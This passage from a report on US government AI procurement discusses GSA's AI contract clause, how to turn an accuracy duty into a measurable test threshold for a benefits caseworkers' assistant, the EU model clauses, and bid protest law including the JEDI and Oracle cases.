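In other places the two aims conflict. The June draft required controls that keep the contractor's staff from viewing government data during normal operations. Developers often have people review suspicious conversations, partly to find out how a model fails, and the Coalition asked whether the draft would still allow this. According to Will, the final text allows security, maintenance and support providers access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A supplier can argue that this covers urgent safety reviews, but it is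 less clear that it covers routine ones.

The Coalition also objected to the June rule that a contractor could use feedback containing government data only to perform that contract, not to improve its product. A caseworker who reports a bad answer usually has to describe the claimant's file, so the supplier might fix the fault only for that agency. The benefits agency could avoid much of this problem by rewriting the failed case with invented facts and giving the supplier permission to use it.

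In both drafts, GSA took its definition of "incident" from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which concerns threats to information and computer systems. That definition covers a data breach but not a run of wrong answers about eligibility. The Coalition asked GSA to define AI incidents separately because its members wanted to know what to report. A separate definition would also help the agency. The benefits agency needs to write its own, perhaps covering any repeated error that could change a payment.

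The clause's most original safety provision requires contractors to summarize an AI agent's recorded actions, the sources it retrieved and the models it used. Contractors only have to summarize what the system already records, and GSA warns that the record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". But a supervisor could still use it to see that the assistant had consulted last year's income limits. If the system can't produce a summary when the contract is awarded, the contractor may offer an interim method while it makes best efforts to build one, so the agency should ask to see a summary before it signs.

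### The objections and GSA's response

Suppliers objected most strongly to duties they could not guarantee to meet. The June draft stated that a model "must be truthful". The Coalition replied that every language model makes factual errors, so a contractor would be in breach from the first day. It proposed requiring "commercially reasonable efforts" instead, and GSA settled on "reasonable efforts".

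The objection was sound, but that solution was not the only one. If no model is right every time, a buyer can set a pass mark below 100%. The Coalition suggested something similar for political neutrality, asking GSA to use "objective, testable criteria" or an established evaluation framework. GSA removed most of the neutrality language instead of making it measurable.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted that removal with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). She considered the requirement unworkable both technically and contractually. Civil liberties groups were relieved but wary. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could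 still use the wording to put political pressure on vendors, though with less room than before.

OMB's memorandum still requires contract terms on both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. GSA's final clause covers accuracy but no longer bans building partisan judgments into a model, so an agency that relies on the clause alone may not fully comply with the memorandum.

Suppliers also complained about being held responsible for other companies. In June GSA wrote separate companion clauses for the company that develops a model, the one that hosts it, the one that adapts it and the one that delivers the finished product. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out that the duties would apply to companies that might not be parties to the prime contract. The Coalition said large developers sell on fixed terms and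 don't accept a customer's clauses or sign a statement of compliance for each contract.

The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC 2026). These developers may have posted their weights online years earlier and may not know who uses them. Nvidia argued that duties should fall on whoever handles the data rather than on whoever developed the model.

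GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach. A subcontractor is now a company that "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data" in connection with the contract. This definition works well for privacy, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but less well for safety. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data and so may fall outside the clause. Yet the developer built the guardrails, and the prime contractor, which remains responsible, may be unable to change them.

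GSA also changed how a prime contractor must check its suppliers. In June the contractor had to "exercise due diligence" in choosing and overseeing them, and now it must use best efforts to exercise that diligence. Will describes this as a stricter standard. Read literally, it could be weaker, because a contractor could try hard to carry out a check without completing it. A contractor can also use a record of its due diligence to help demonstrate compliance. The benefits agency should therefore still ask for the developer's own written commitment.

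Several other comments led to clear improvements. In June, GSA had left the cap on decommissioning costs blank for each contracting officer to fill in, and the Coalition objected that companies could not price an unknown risk. Suppliers now know the figure in advance. GSA also narrowed "any known non-adherence", which could have included a late form, to a material violation. It agreed that a company keeps its rights in material it develops independently after the contract begins, as well as in what it owned before the contract.

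The clause's definition of government data shows Tillipman's influence. At a hearing in July, she proposed asking three questions about a record: whether it results from government use, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether several records together could do so even if no single one does. GSA put nearly the same test into the clause. The test could protect a log from the benefits agency showing a sudden rise in questions about one kind of disability claim, because the rise might reveal whom the agency planned to investigate.

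Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that seriously objected to the June draft. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw many improvements in the final version but said parts of it could still keep companies out of the federal market. GSA rejected the Coalition's request to extend the exemption for common commercial products to business software with AI features, and the final clause expressly covers such software.

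It also proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those that had accepted, an idea that deserves more attention. Each reseller would then avoid a negotiation it is bound to lose. GSA already negotiates OneGov prices with these developers, so it could ask for safety commitments in the same meetings.

### Turning a vague duty into a measurable one

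The benefits agency can keep GSA's clause and add a more precise performance requirement to its order. The duty most in need of work is the one to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. A measurable version has to settle six matters, and for the caseworkers' assistant the wording might be:

| Element | Wording in the order |
|---|---|
| Metric | "An answer is correct if it gives the result in the agency's answer key and cites a rule that supports it. A refusal to answer is incorrect." |
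| Test set | "The agency will use 2,000 cases that the contractor has not seen. In 200 of them, the file lacks a fact needed to decide the claim, and the correct answer identifies that fact." |
| Threshold | "The assistant shall answer at least 1,900 of the 2,000 cases correctly, including at least 180 of the 200 incomplete cases." |
| Timing | "The agency will run the test before acceptance, before any replacement model reaches caseworkers, and once every quarter." |
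| Evidence | "The agency will record the model version, settings, answer and mark for each case. Within five working days it will give the contractor the totals for each subject and ten of the failed cases." |
| Consequence | "If the assistant misses either threshold, the agency may withhold acceptance or suspend use. Within 30 days the contractor shall, at no charge, correct the assistant or restore the last version that passed. A second consecutive failure is a failure to meet a material requirement of this order." |

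The 200 incomplete cases allow the agency to count how often the assistant does "acknowledge uncertainty". They need their own threshold because the overall mark allows 100 errors. An assistant that handled all 1,800 complete files perfectly could guess wrongly in half of the incomplete ones and still pass with exactly 1,900. These may be the most harmful errors in real work, because a caseworker who receives a confident answer has no reason to ask the claimant for the missing document.

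Requiring a supporting rule stops the assistant from passing by luck. Many eligibility questions have only two possible answers, and a model can reach the right one for a bad reason. The rule also gives a caseworker something to check.

Marking 2,000 answers at three minutes each would take one person 100 hours, or 400 hours a year for the quarterly tests alone. The agency can reduce this by writing an answer key with results that software can match, such as "eligible", "not eligible" and "income record missing". Staff could then concentrate on whether the cited rules support the answers. If two markers disagree, a named supervisor should decide, because a contractor that has lost money will examine every doubtful mark.

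Disclosing ten failed cases is a compromise between keeping the test secret and giving the contractor enough detail to repair the assistant or contest a result. After each round, the agency should replace those ten cases with new ones of similar difficulty and ask someone outside the project to confirm that the difficulty is similar.

The same test can clarify GSA's notice duty. The order could state that changes that materially degrade performance include any that take the assistant below either threshold. It could also require the contractor to run its own set of test cases before each update. The contractor would then identify a harmful change before it reached caseworkers, and could not avoid the seven-day deadline by not testing.

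This wording covers accuracy but not whether the assistant reveals one claimant's records to another or follows a malicious instruction hidden in an uploaded letter. Each of those risks needs its own metric and test cases. An agency with little time should start with the failures that would do the most damage, because a dozen half-finished tests would be hard to enforce.

### The European Union's model clauses

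The EU model contractual clauses for AI are voluntary terms that European public buyers can attach to a larger contract, which covers matters such as price, acceptance and liability. A network of buyers supported by the European Commission published the first version in 2023 and updated it in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems.

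The benefits agency's assistant would probably need the full version in Europe, because the AI Act generally treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The full clauses take their subjects from the Act, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, so they cover the system itself much more than GSA's clause does. GSA's clause is more detailed about government data, the retirement of models and the buyer's right to run automated tests.

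Neither document sets a universal pass mark, and one that suited both a translation tool and a benefits assistant would be hard to write. The European document instead has annexes in which the parties describe the system's accuracy and how they will measure it. An auditor can easily see if an annex is empty, though a buyer can fill it in badly. European buyers who forget to fill one in still have some protection because the AI Act places duties directly on the companies that provide high-risk systems, whereas an American agency has only its contract to rely on.

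GSA could borrow the idea by adding two blanks to its clause, one for a test and one for a minimum score. Suppliers disliked the blank for the liability cap because a contracting officer might not fill it in until award. If GSA required agencies to complete the new blanks in the solicitation, vendors would know the standard before they set a price.

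## Defending the term before offers are due

Once an agency publishes its solicitation, a supplier that objects to a safety term can challenge it through a pre-award protest at GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. The agency ordinarily can't award the contract while GAO considers a protest. The supplier must be an actual or prospective bidder, so it can protest before submitting an offer.

### The deadline

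A company that sees a flaw in a solicitation must protest before initial offers are due, under the regulations in GAO's *Reference Materials*. *FCN Inc* (2026) shows how strictly GAO applies this deadline. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to move about 10,000 virtual machines (simulated computers) to a new platform, and its solicitation listed Nutanix products "or equal". FCN, a reseller, protested in time that several requirements were unnecessary, but it added only after reading the agency's reply that nobody could tell what an "equal" to each listed product had to do.

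GAO found that the solicitation did not connect its 40-odd required characteristics to those products. It still dismissed the objection, because FCN could have noticed this before quotations closed in February. GAO refused to reconsider in June.

The statute on protests in court sets no such deadline, but the Federal Circuit created one in *Blue & Gold Fleet, L.P. v. United States* (2007). A ferry company that had lost a competition complained that the solicitation had left out legal requirements on workers' pay. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Timeliness Rule Sinks Ferry's Protest*, the court held that a bidder who fails to object to an obvious error before bidding closes waives the objection. Otherwise a company could keep quiet about a flaw and use it to restart the competition if it lost.

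The Federal Circuit later applied the rule wherever a company could have objected before award, as Wiley explained in *Extension of the Applicability of Blue & Gold to All Pre-Award Contexts* (2012). A company also can't preserve its objection by staying out of the competition. In *Utech, Inc. v. US* (2026), the Federal Circuit described the lower court's dismissal of a suit by a company that had neither submitted a proposal nor protested before the due date.

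A supplier that bids on the benefits agency's order therefore can't argue after losing that 95% was too high. The main exception is a hidden ambiguity that a reasonable bidder would not have noticed in time. After the deadline, a clear safety term is thus much harder to challenge than a vague one.

GAO could hear FCN's protest only because the order's expected value exceeded $35 million, the minimum for protesting orders under the NASA contract the IRS was using. That minimum does not apply to Schedule orders, so the benefits agency's $12 million order is open to protest.

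### Terms that restrict competition

The most obvious objection to a term is that it excludes capable companies for no good reason. The agency must then show that the requirement is reasonably necessary to meet its needs, and GAO asks whether the explanation can "withstand logical scrutiny". A supplier does not win by showing that it would have chosen differently. Being unable to meet the requirement is not enough either, as GAO told a company that objected to an accreditation rule (PubKGroup, *Offeror's Inability to Satisfy Solicitation Requirement Does Not Make Requirement Unduly Restrictive*).

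In *FCN*, the IRS required disaster recovery software that was part of the platform. It explained that a separately licensed product could get out of sync with the platform's updates and endanger the migration. GAO accepted this reason and the agency's reasons for the other challenged requirements.

The Army offered more evidence in GAO's *Intelligence Consulting Enterprise Solutions, Inc* (2026). It planned to award up to 350 professional services contracts and barred bidders from citing classified work as past experience. A security officer explained in a sworn statement that the buying office might lack the clearances and computer systems to receive what bidders sent. Another official found that 3 of the 338 orders under one predecessor contract had involved classified work. GAO called the Army's decision "eminently rational".

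The Army lost on another point in the same case. It had barred small businesses from forming teams to bid, and GAO found that the ban violated the Small Business Act. An agency can't keep a term that violates a statute or regulation, even if it has a good reason for it. CGI defeated unusual payment terms in a commercial purchase on the same ground.

Agencies also lose protests when they give weak reasons for their requirements. In September 2024, GAO sustained a protest by Wilson 5 Service Company over what GSA required bidders to demonstrate for building maintenance work in Georgia. GSA had used Schedule procedures, as the benefits agency will. Owen, a consultant at Crowell & Moring, calls "unduly restrictive" one of the most successful grounds for protesting a solicitation.

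GAO will consider explanations that an agency gives after a company protests, and some of the IRS's explanations came from its legal brief. But courts generally judge a decision on the reasons the agency had at the time. The benefits agency can't control whether a supplier files with GAO or in court, so it should write down its reasons before it publishes the term.

### Ambiguous terms

A solicitation must be clear enough for bidders to prepare their offers intelligently and compete on a common basis. It is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading. The agency has to defend a term by pointing to the solicitation's wording, because bidders can't use an explanation of what officials meant if they were never given it.

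GAO reads the solicitation as a whole, which defeats many of these complaints. In one protest, the Army had received more than 2,500 questions about its professional services contracts and had answered some by referring bidders back to the text. The protester argued that two sections conflicted over which industry codes earned points. GAO compared them, found only one reasonable reading, and held that an unhelpful answer does not matter if the solicitation is clear without it.

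Some complaints succeed. Mondaq's *Bid protest unreasonable and ambiguous solicitation terms sink procurements* covers both the Wilson 5 decision and one from nine days earlier, in which MAXIMUS Federal Services won its own pre-award protest.

AI terms are unusually open to this objection because much of their vocabulary has no settled meaning. If a solicitation requires only that an assistant be "safe and accurate", one vendor may price a system that cites a rule for every answer, and another a filter for offensive language. The agency couldn't sensibly compare their offers.

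### Terms that favour one supplier

An agency can require one company's product by name only if the product is essential to the agency's needs and market research shows that other products can't meet them. When the Agriculture Department limited a purchase to Microsoft products, it explained why it needed them but not why the alternatives wouldn't meet its needs, so GAO sustained the protest, according to PubKGroup's *Agency Failed to Properly Justify Solicitation's Brand-Name Restriction*.

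Adding "or equal" lowers the burden, provided the agency will really consider an equal product. FCN called the IRS purchase a "de facto sole source procurement" because the list named so many Nutanix items, but GAO rejected the claim because vendors could offer substitutes.

An agency can't make up for missing reasoning by citing the President. In *GovCIO* (August 2025), the Court of Federal Claims rejected the administration's justification for buying from a single source. The law firm Pillsbury summarises the ruling as "Executive Orders Don't Trump the FAR".

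A safety term can also favour one supplier without naming it, for example by requiring features copied from that supplier's product. The agency has to show that it needs those features, so the dispute is then about whether the term is too restrictive.

### National defence and human safety

Agencies have more discretion when a requirement concerns national defence or human safety. GAO lets them seek "not just reasonable results, but the highest possible reliability and/or effectiveness", in the words of a 2013 decision. GAO was already applying this doctrine in 1997.

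A protest over a new Marine Corps parachute system is a useful precedent for AI because the parties had no established standard to rely on. The Marines doubted that the tests for the previous parachute could achieve the highest possible safety, so they adopted and modified requirements from another standard. The protester wanted stricter requirements. PubKGroup, a news service on government contracts, reports that GAO denied the protest because the company had offered no alternative standard and no data showing that the agency's method was inadequate.

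GAO has also applied the doctrine to modest risks. The Defense Logistics Agency required equipment with an external system for picking up items because an internal one would make workers bend over more often. According to PubKGroup, GAO treated the ergonomics as a matter of human safety and declined to question the agency's conclusions.

Under the doctrine, an agency has more freedom to choose a high standard, but it must still explain how the requirement relates to the danger. In a 2014 case about a defence or safety requirement, GAO expected a rational justification that could survive logical scrutiny.

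"Human safety" is also narrower than "AI safety". An AI system that guides aircraft or recommends drug doses would probably qualify. The benefits assistant is a harder case, because a wrong answer usually costs a claimant money and causes physical harm only indirectly, such as when someone can no longer afford medicine. The agency could argue that such indirect harm qualifies, but it should prepare a record that would satisfy the ordinary test.

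An agency's discretion also lets it weaken safety requirements. The IRS once relaxed a solicitation so that only cloud components needed FedRAMP security authorisation. The software company Appian protested that the IRS had weakened its cybersecurity to suit a competitor. PubKGroup reports that GAO refused to consider the argument because it hears protests to protect competition, not a company's interest in stricter specifications. Pre-award protests can therefore remove or soften a safety term but will rarely add one.

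### The JEDI cloud protests

The best-known fight over a minimum technical requirement concerned the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud computing contract that the Pentagon put out for bids in July 2018. It was worth up to $10 billion over ten years and would go to a single company. The Pentagon wanted JEDI to host 80% of its applications, including some that handled its most sensitive information.

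Bidders who failed any of the initial "gate criteria" were eliminated. Under Gate 1.2, a bidder needed three existing data centres in the United States, each at least 150 miles from the others. On the day the bidder submitted its proposal, each centre had to provide certain services with FedRAMP Moderate authorisation, the Pentagon's minimum for its least sensitive data. Oracle did not meet the FedRAMP requirement.

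Oracle filed a protest with GAO in August 2018, arguing that the Pentagon had no legitimate need for FedRAMP authorisation and could check security after the award anyway. The Pentagon replied in a memorandum that the winner would soon have to meet much stricter requirements. It considered the risk that a company below the Moderate level at the proposal date might never reach the higher level unacceptable. An official later testified that Moderate covered 325 requirements and the next level added about 145.

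GAO denied the protest in November 2018. An agency generally may not demand proof of an ability before it becomes relevant, but it can ask for evidence with the proposal if it has a reasonable basis for wanting it that early. GAO found that the memorandum provided that basis, and GAO gave the Pentagon extra discretion because the requirement concerned national security.

Oracle also objected to a gate that required an online marketplace for other companies' software, saying that most cloud vendors did not typically offer one. The Pentagon produced Oracle's reply to the Pentagon's market research, in which Oracle had advertised a marketplace with more than 4,000 partner apps and services.

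Oracle sued in the Court of Federal Claims in December 2018, and the Pentagon excluded it from the competition while the case was pending. According to the court, Oracle was by then mainly challenging the choice of a single winner, the gates, and officials' conflicts of interest.

In July 2019 Judge Bruggink agreed with part of the first challenge, although GAO had found no violation. Congress had restricted large single-winner contracts, and the Pentagon relied on an exception that required prices for specific tasks at the time of award. JEDI allowed the winner to add services that did not exist yet, so nobody could have priced them.

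Oracle still lost. The judge found that Gate 1.2 reflected the Pentagon's minimum needs and called it "a useful proxy" for the stricter requirements to come. He reasoned that with several winners, data would have to move between more systems and the security concerns would "ratchet up, not down". The Pentagon would therefore have kept the gate, and Oracle would have failed it in a lawful competition too.

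The Federal Circuit affirmed the ruling in September 2020 in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States*. It agreed that the decision to choose a single winner was unlawful but had not harmed Oracle, which had no substantial chance of winning. Oracle pointed out that it had since obtained FedRAMP Moderate authorisation, but the court considered that irrelevant because it was reviewing the solicitation as of the time Oracle protested.

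Oracle also argued that the competition was not really open, because the Pentagon knew that only Amazon and Microsoft could pass. This argument could recur in a dispute over AI. The court replied that every responsible company was free to submit a proposal, and that a requirement does not become improper because some companies can't meet it.

Oracle also called Gate 1.2 a "qualification requirement", which by statute means testing or another quality demonstration that a bidder must complete before award. An agency normally has to justify such a requirement in writing first. The court distinguished requirements intrinsic to the job from extraneous ones. For example, an airline bidding on emergency military flights may have to show that it already has enough certified pilots, because it will need them on the first day. In an earlier case, the government required the manufacturer of aircraft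 hangar doors to be prequalified or to have made similar doors before. That requirement was extraneous, whereas Gate 1.2 concerned the data centres that the Pentagon might use.

Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in October 2019, Amazon protested, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

### From a cloud gate to an AI threshold

Under *Oracle*, a minimum AI safety score can stand even if only two companies reach it, provided the score measures something the agency needs for the contract. A test on the benefits agency's own cases closely resembles the work under the contract. A general safety certificate, or a place on a list of approved models, looks more like the rule for hangar doors and would probably need a separate written justification.

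The case also supports testing in stages. The benefits agency could require 88% on 200 test cases when vendors submit quotations and 95% on the full 2,000 before it accepts the assistant. It would have to explain why a product below 88% is unlikely to reach 95% in the time available, perhaps by citing how much vendors improved their scores during earlier trials.

A lawful minimum requirement can also protect the rest of a purchase from legal challenge, because a company that fails to meet it will struggle to show that it was harmed by any other mistake the agency made. Agencies could abuse this by choosing a threshold that excludes a troublesome bidder. Oracle argued something similar, that the Pentagon had designed the gates to limit the number of proposals. The main safeguard is that the agency must show a real need for the threshold.

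An AI threshold would be harder to defend than Gate 1.2 in one respect. FedRAMP was an existing, government-wide standard that set out requirements for companies. No comparable standard exists for the accuracy of a benefits assistant, so the agency must justify both its test and its pass mark. The parachute decision suggests that the agency may build its own standard when no accepted one exists, although the Marines could also rely on the human-safety doctrine.

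### Protests over AI terms since 2024

No published decision since 2024 appears to have ruled on whether an AI testing, security or disclosure term in a solicitation was too strict or too vague. In the closest case, Ask Sage, which sells access to AI models, protested GSA's OneGov discounts, first the $1 deals for OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in August 2025 and later Google's 47-cent deal. It objected to the first two partly on security grounds, saying the products lacked FedRAMP authorisation and did not satisfy export rules for military technology, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

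GAO never considered whether that was true. In December it dismissed Ask Sage's protests over the OpenAI and Anthropic deals because GSA had made the deals by modifying a Schedule contract held by the reseller Carahsoft, and GAO (2025) treats modifications as contract administration. Ask Sage replied that the changes went far beyond the original contract. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that GAO would not hear this argument either, because Ask Sage also sold through Carahsoft and so would have been a supplier to the bidder rather than a bidder.

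The same reasoning probably protects GSA's AI clause when GSA adds it to existing Schedule contracts, since that is also a modification. It would not protect a term that the benefits agency writes into its own request for quotations. A developer that sells only through resellers may have to persuade one of them to protest such a term.

The lack of decisions does not mean that suppliers have accepted AI terms, because agencies often change a solicitation before GAO rules. In 2026, several other companies protested the Army's professional services solicitation. The Army issued three amendments in response, and the protests ended without a decision on the merits. If an agency deletes an AI testing requirement after a complaint, outsiders may never learn why.

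For now, an agency has to rely on cases about cloud security, parachutes and ordinary software. These cases are reasonably favourable, but GAO has not yet had to decide how much an agency must reveal about a secret test, or how to treat a pass mark for a system whose answers vary. The first agency to litigate these questions will set an example for the others, so it should have a well-documented file.

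### The case for 95%

The benefits agency needs to justify the 95% accuracy standard in terms of errors and money. Suppose caseworkers ask the assistant 200,000 questions a year. It would give 16,000 wrong answers at 92% accuracy and 10,000 at 95%. If one in 20 of the extra 6,000 errors led to a wrong payment averaging $800, the lower standard would cost $240,000 a year, before counting appeals. The agency should also measure how often caseworkers are right without the assistant. If they already reach 94%, a product that scores 92% could make their work worse. If they reach only 85%, the agency will have to explain why an improvement to 92% isn't enough.

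Trial results are the other important part of the record. If the agency has tested five products and three passed or came close, a supplier will find it hard to argue that the threshold is arbitrary. If none passed, the agency needs evidence that at least one supplier can meet the threshold before delivery, or it may receive no acceptable quotations.

A precise cut-off creates a further problem, because the 2,000 cases are only a sample of the questions that caseworkers will ask. If the agency drew the cases at random, an assistant with a true accuracy of 96% would pass about 99 times in 100, and one at 94% about 3 times in 100. One at exactly 95% would fail nearly half the time. A supplier with 1,894 correct answers could fairly blame bad luck. Every pass mark produces near misses, so this alone shouldn't defeat the term. Still, the agency could announce in advance that any product scoring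 from 1,880 to 1,899 may take a second test on new cases.

The table shows versions of the term that a supplier could attack more easily.

| Weak version | Likely objection | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The file says only that 95% is "industry best practice" | Unduly restrictive: the agency has shown no need of its own | Record the cost of errors, caseworkers' accuracy and the trial results before publishing |
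| The agency has not finished the test when quotations are due | Ambiguous: vendors can't tell what they must achieve or what it will cost | Finish the test first; publish its subjects, the marking rules and 50 sample cases |
| The answer key treats one developer's model as the authority on correct answers | Favours that developer: rivals lose marks for disagreeing with it | Have benefits specialists write the key from the agency's rules |
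| The test runs only inside one company's evaluation software | Favours that company: other products can't take the test | Supply the questions in a common file format and accept answers from any system |

Keeping the 2,000 cases secret is hard to defend when one vendor knows more about them than the other vendors do, for example because it helped build the test or saw the cases during a pilot. Before requesting quotations, the agency should replace any cases that vendor saw.

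## Scoring offers on safety and defending the award

After the agency compares quotations, a losing vendor can challenge the comparison. How far the vendor can base that challenge on safety depends on whether the solicitation made the safety term a pass-or-fail requirement, a factor that evaluators score, or a promise that the winner must keep after award.

### Three roles for a safety term

Suppose three vendors take the benefits agency's 2,000-case test before it chooses between them, and their quotations are otherwise equal.

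| Vendor | Correct answers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,940 (97%) | $12 million |
| B | 1,910 (95.5%) | $10.5 million |
| C | 1,860 (93%) | $9 million |

If 95% is a pass-or-fail requirement, the agency eliminates C and buys from B, the cheaper of the two that passed. A gets no credit for its 30 extra correct answers, and it can't complain that its product is safer, because the agency had said it would consider only whether each product passed. The losers can still make narrow, factual arguments, with A claiming that B did not pass and C claiming that the agency graded its answers too harshly.

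If accuracy is a scored factor, the agency may pay more for A, but it has to explain why the extra accuracy is worth $1.5 million. At 200,000 questions a year, A would make 9,000 fewer errors than B over three years. If one error in 20 led to a wrong payment averaging $800, A would prevent $360,000 of wrong payments. An official who chose A would have to justify the remaining $1.14 million with other benefits, perhaps fewer appeals. Scoring also gives a losing bidder more to challenge, including each score, the weight of each factor and the final trade-off between quality and price.

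If the agency asks only for a promise to reach 95% after award, C can win on price. GAO ordinarily treats whether a contractor keeps its promises as a matter of contract administration, which it leaves to the agency. A losing vendor therefore can't protest merely because it expects C to fail, but it can protest if C's quotation contradicted the promise or if C misrepresented something the agency relied on, such as an earlier test score.

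If an agency tests in stages, vendors must reach a lower mark at quotation and promise to reach 95% before acceptance. A losing vendor could dispute whether the winner reached the lower mark, but only the agency would decide what to do if the winner later missed 95%.

### Grounds for challenging an award

GAO and the Court of Federal Claims review whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable, followed the solicitation and complied with procurement law, but they don't rescore the offers. No published decision appears to have overturned an award because an agency misjudged the safety of an AI system, so the closest guides are cases about cloud services and other software.

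An agency may not judge offers on criteria it never announced, but it needn't publish every question its evaluators will ask. In *Office Design Group v. United States* (2020), a dispute over furniture for veterans' hospitals, the Federal Circuit accepted scoring questions that bidders had not seen, because the questions were closely connected to a published factor. If the benefits agency announces "accuracy" as a factor, it can probably penalise an assistant for guessing when a file lacks a necessary fact. It would have a weak case for also deducting points because a vendor would not describe its training data. Raytheon argued that it had been judged on an unannounced criterion, concerning falling debris, after it lost its place in the missile interceptor programme.

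Unequal treatment is hard to prove. Under *Office Design Group*, a losing vendor must show that the agency marked it down for faults "substantively indistinguishable" from those it excused in another offer. Testing AI systems creates many opportunities for unequal treatment. One vendor may get a second run after a software crash, or learn which settings work best during an informal call. The agency should set the number of runs, the time allowed and the help available before any vendor starts.

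An agency that relaxes a safety term only for the winner can lose a bid protest, as the CIA did over its first large cloud contract, worth up to $600 million. The solicitation required a guarantee that software would be free of viruses and other malicious code. After choosing Amazon, the CIA narrowed that guarantee in final negotiations without offering IBM the same change. GAO sustained IBM's protest in June 2013, partly for this reason and partly because the CIA had not compared prices on a common basis, and recommended reopening the competition.

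Amazon then sued, and in October 2013 the Court of Federal Claims ruled in its favour, finding that IBM never had a substantial chance of winning. A protester must show that the agency's error harmed its own prospects. A rival far behind on price and quality therefore can't overturn an award just by proving that the agency waived a security requirement, even an important one.

The agency's records also need to support the score. In 2021 the National Security Agency chose Amazon over Microsoft for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft protested, and GAO found parts of the technical evaluation unreasonable and recommended a new one. The agency then chose Amazon again. For an AI test, the record should include the model's answers as well as the marks. A language model may answer the same question differently next time, so without the original answers the agency could not show why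 it marked an answer wrong.

An agency may not accept an offer that fails a material requirement of the solicitation. In February 2020 the Court of Federal Claims halted work on the JEDI cloud contract because Amazon was likely to prove that Microsoft had priced storage that did not meet the Pentagon's specification. The same rule lets an agency reject a deficient offer. Law360's *GAO Says Warranty Gaps Reasonably Sank $5M Roofing Bid* reports that the Air Force reasonably rejected a Texas company's bid because of its warranty coverage for hail and wind damage.

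For AI, this kind of failure is most likely to occur in the small print. A reseller may promise notice of model changes but attach the developer's standard terms, which let the developer replace the model without notice. If the agency orders anyway, a losing vendor can argue that the reseller rejected a material term. Before ordering, the agency should ask for a corrected quotation and treat the other vendors the same way.

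Schedule purchases carry an additional risk because Schedule procedures cover only items on the vendor's Schedule contract. In *Symplicity Corporation* (2003), GAO sustained a protest over an order for the federal jobs website because the winner's Schedule contract did not cover everything it had offered. A protest could succeed for the same reason if a vendor's quotation includes an outside firm's safety testing that its Schedule contract doesn't cover.

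Agencies can also lose a protest by excluding an offer unfairly. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) notes that 2025 was the first year GAO listed "unreasonable rejection of proposal" among the most common grounds for sustaining protests. Pass-or-fail safety tests make this ground more relevant, because a vendor that has 1,899 correct answers and needs one more to pass has good reason to contest how an answer was marked.

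### The automatic stay and the 100-day limit

Under the Competition in Contracting Act, an agency must suspend the winner's work on a contract if it receives GAO's notice of a protest within 10 days after award. Where the law requires a debriefing (a meeting or letter explaining why a bidder lost), the agency must also suspend work if the notice arrives within five days after the date it offered for the debriefing. Buyers using the Schedule owe losing vendors only a brief explanation, so the debriefing rule does not extend the 10-day deadline for Schedule purchases.

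A protest can meet GAO's filing deadline and still come too late for a stay of the work. A company generally has 10 days to protest after it learns, or should have learned, of the problem. If the benefits agency places its order on 1 March and a vendor discovers a scoring error on 8 March, the vendor can file until 18 March. But the agency has to suspend the work only if it receives GAO's notice of the protest by 11 March.

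The head of the agency's contracting activity can override the stay by finding in writing that performance is in the best interests of the United States, or that urgent and compelling circumstances will not permit waiting. The protester can ask the Court of Federal Claims to review that finding. The benefits agency would struggle to show urgency, because its caseworkers have always worked without an AI assistant and could probably do so for another three months.

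The agency normally sends GAO a report on the protest within 30 days, the protester comments on it, and GAO must decide within 100 days of the filing. A protest in court triggers no automatic stay and has no fixed deadline. Unless the government agrees to wait, the protester must persuade a judge to issue an injunction, and may have to put up money in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. Amazon had to provide $42 million in the JEDI case.

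GAO stated in its annual report of 23 November 2026 that it met the 100-day limit in every protest during fiscal 2026. It stopped work on protests during the government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November 2025 and extended the deadlines for its 249 open cases by up to 43 days, so some could have run for 143 calendar days and still counted as meeting the limit. GAO stayed open during the partial shutdowns of early 2026, and companies' filing deadlines did not change.

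### Schedule orders and task orders

The contract that an order is placed under determines who can challenge the order. Many agencies buy through indefinite-quantity contracts, which set general terms and let officials place task orders for particular work. Congress limited protests over these orders so that agencies could buy quickly.

Outside the Schedule, GAO can hear an ordinary protest over an order only if the order is worth more than $10 million under a civilian agency's contract, or more than $35 million under a contract of the Defense Department, NASA or the Coast Guard. Congress raised the second threshold from $25 million in the fiscal 2025 defence authorization act. GAO can hear a protest over an order of any value if the protester claims that the order exceeds the scope, period or maximum value of the underlying contract.

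The benefits agency's $12 million purchase would therefore face different challenges under different contracts.

| Contract used | Protest at GAO | Protest in court |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple Award Schedule | Yes, at any value | Yes |
| Civilian agency's indefinite-quantity contract | Yes, because the order exceeds $10 million | Only on scope, period or maximum value |
| NASA or Defense Department indefinite-quantity contract | Only on scope, period or maximum value | Only on scope, period or maximum value |

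If the agency ordered through NASA's contract and ignored its own accuracy test when it chose the winner, a losing vendor could complain to an ombudsman but normally could not file a protest. An agency that prefers to avoid scrutiny can therefore lawfully use NASA's contract instead of the Schedule, provided that the contract covers what it wants to buy. Agencies have less reason to avoid the Schedule when they are confident in their evaluations.

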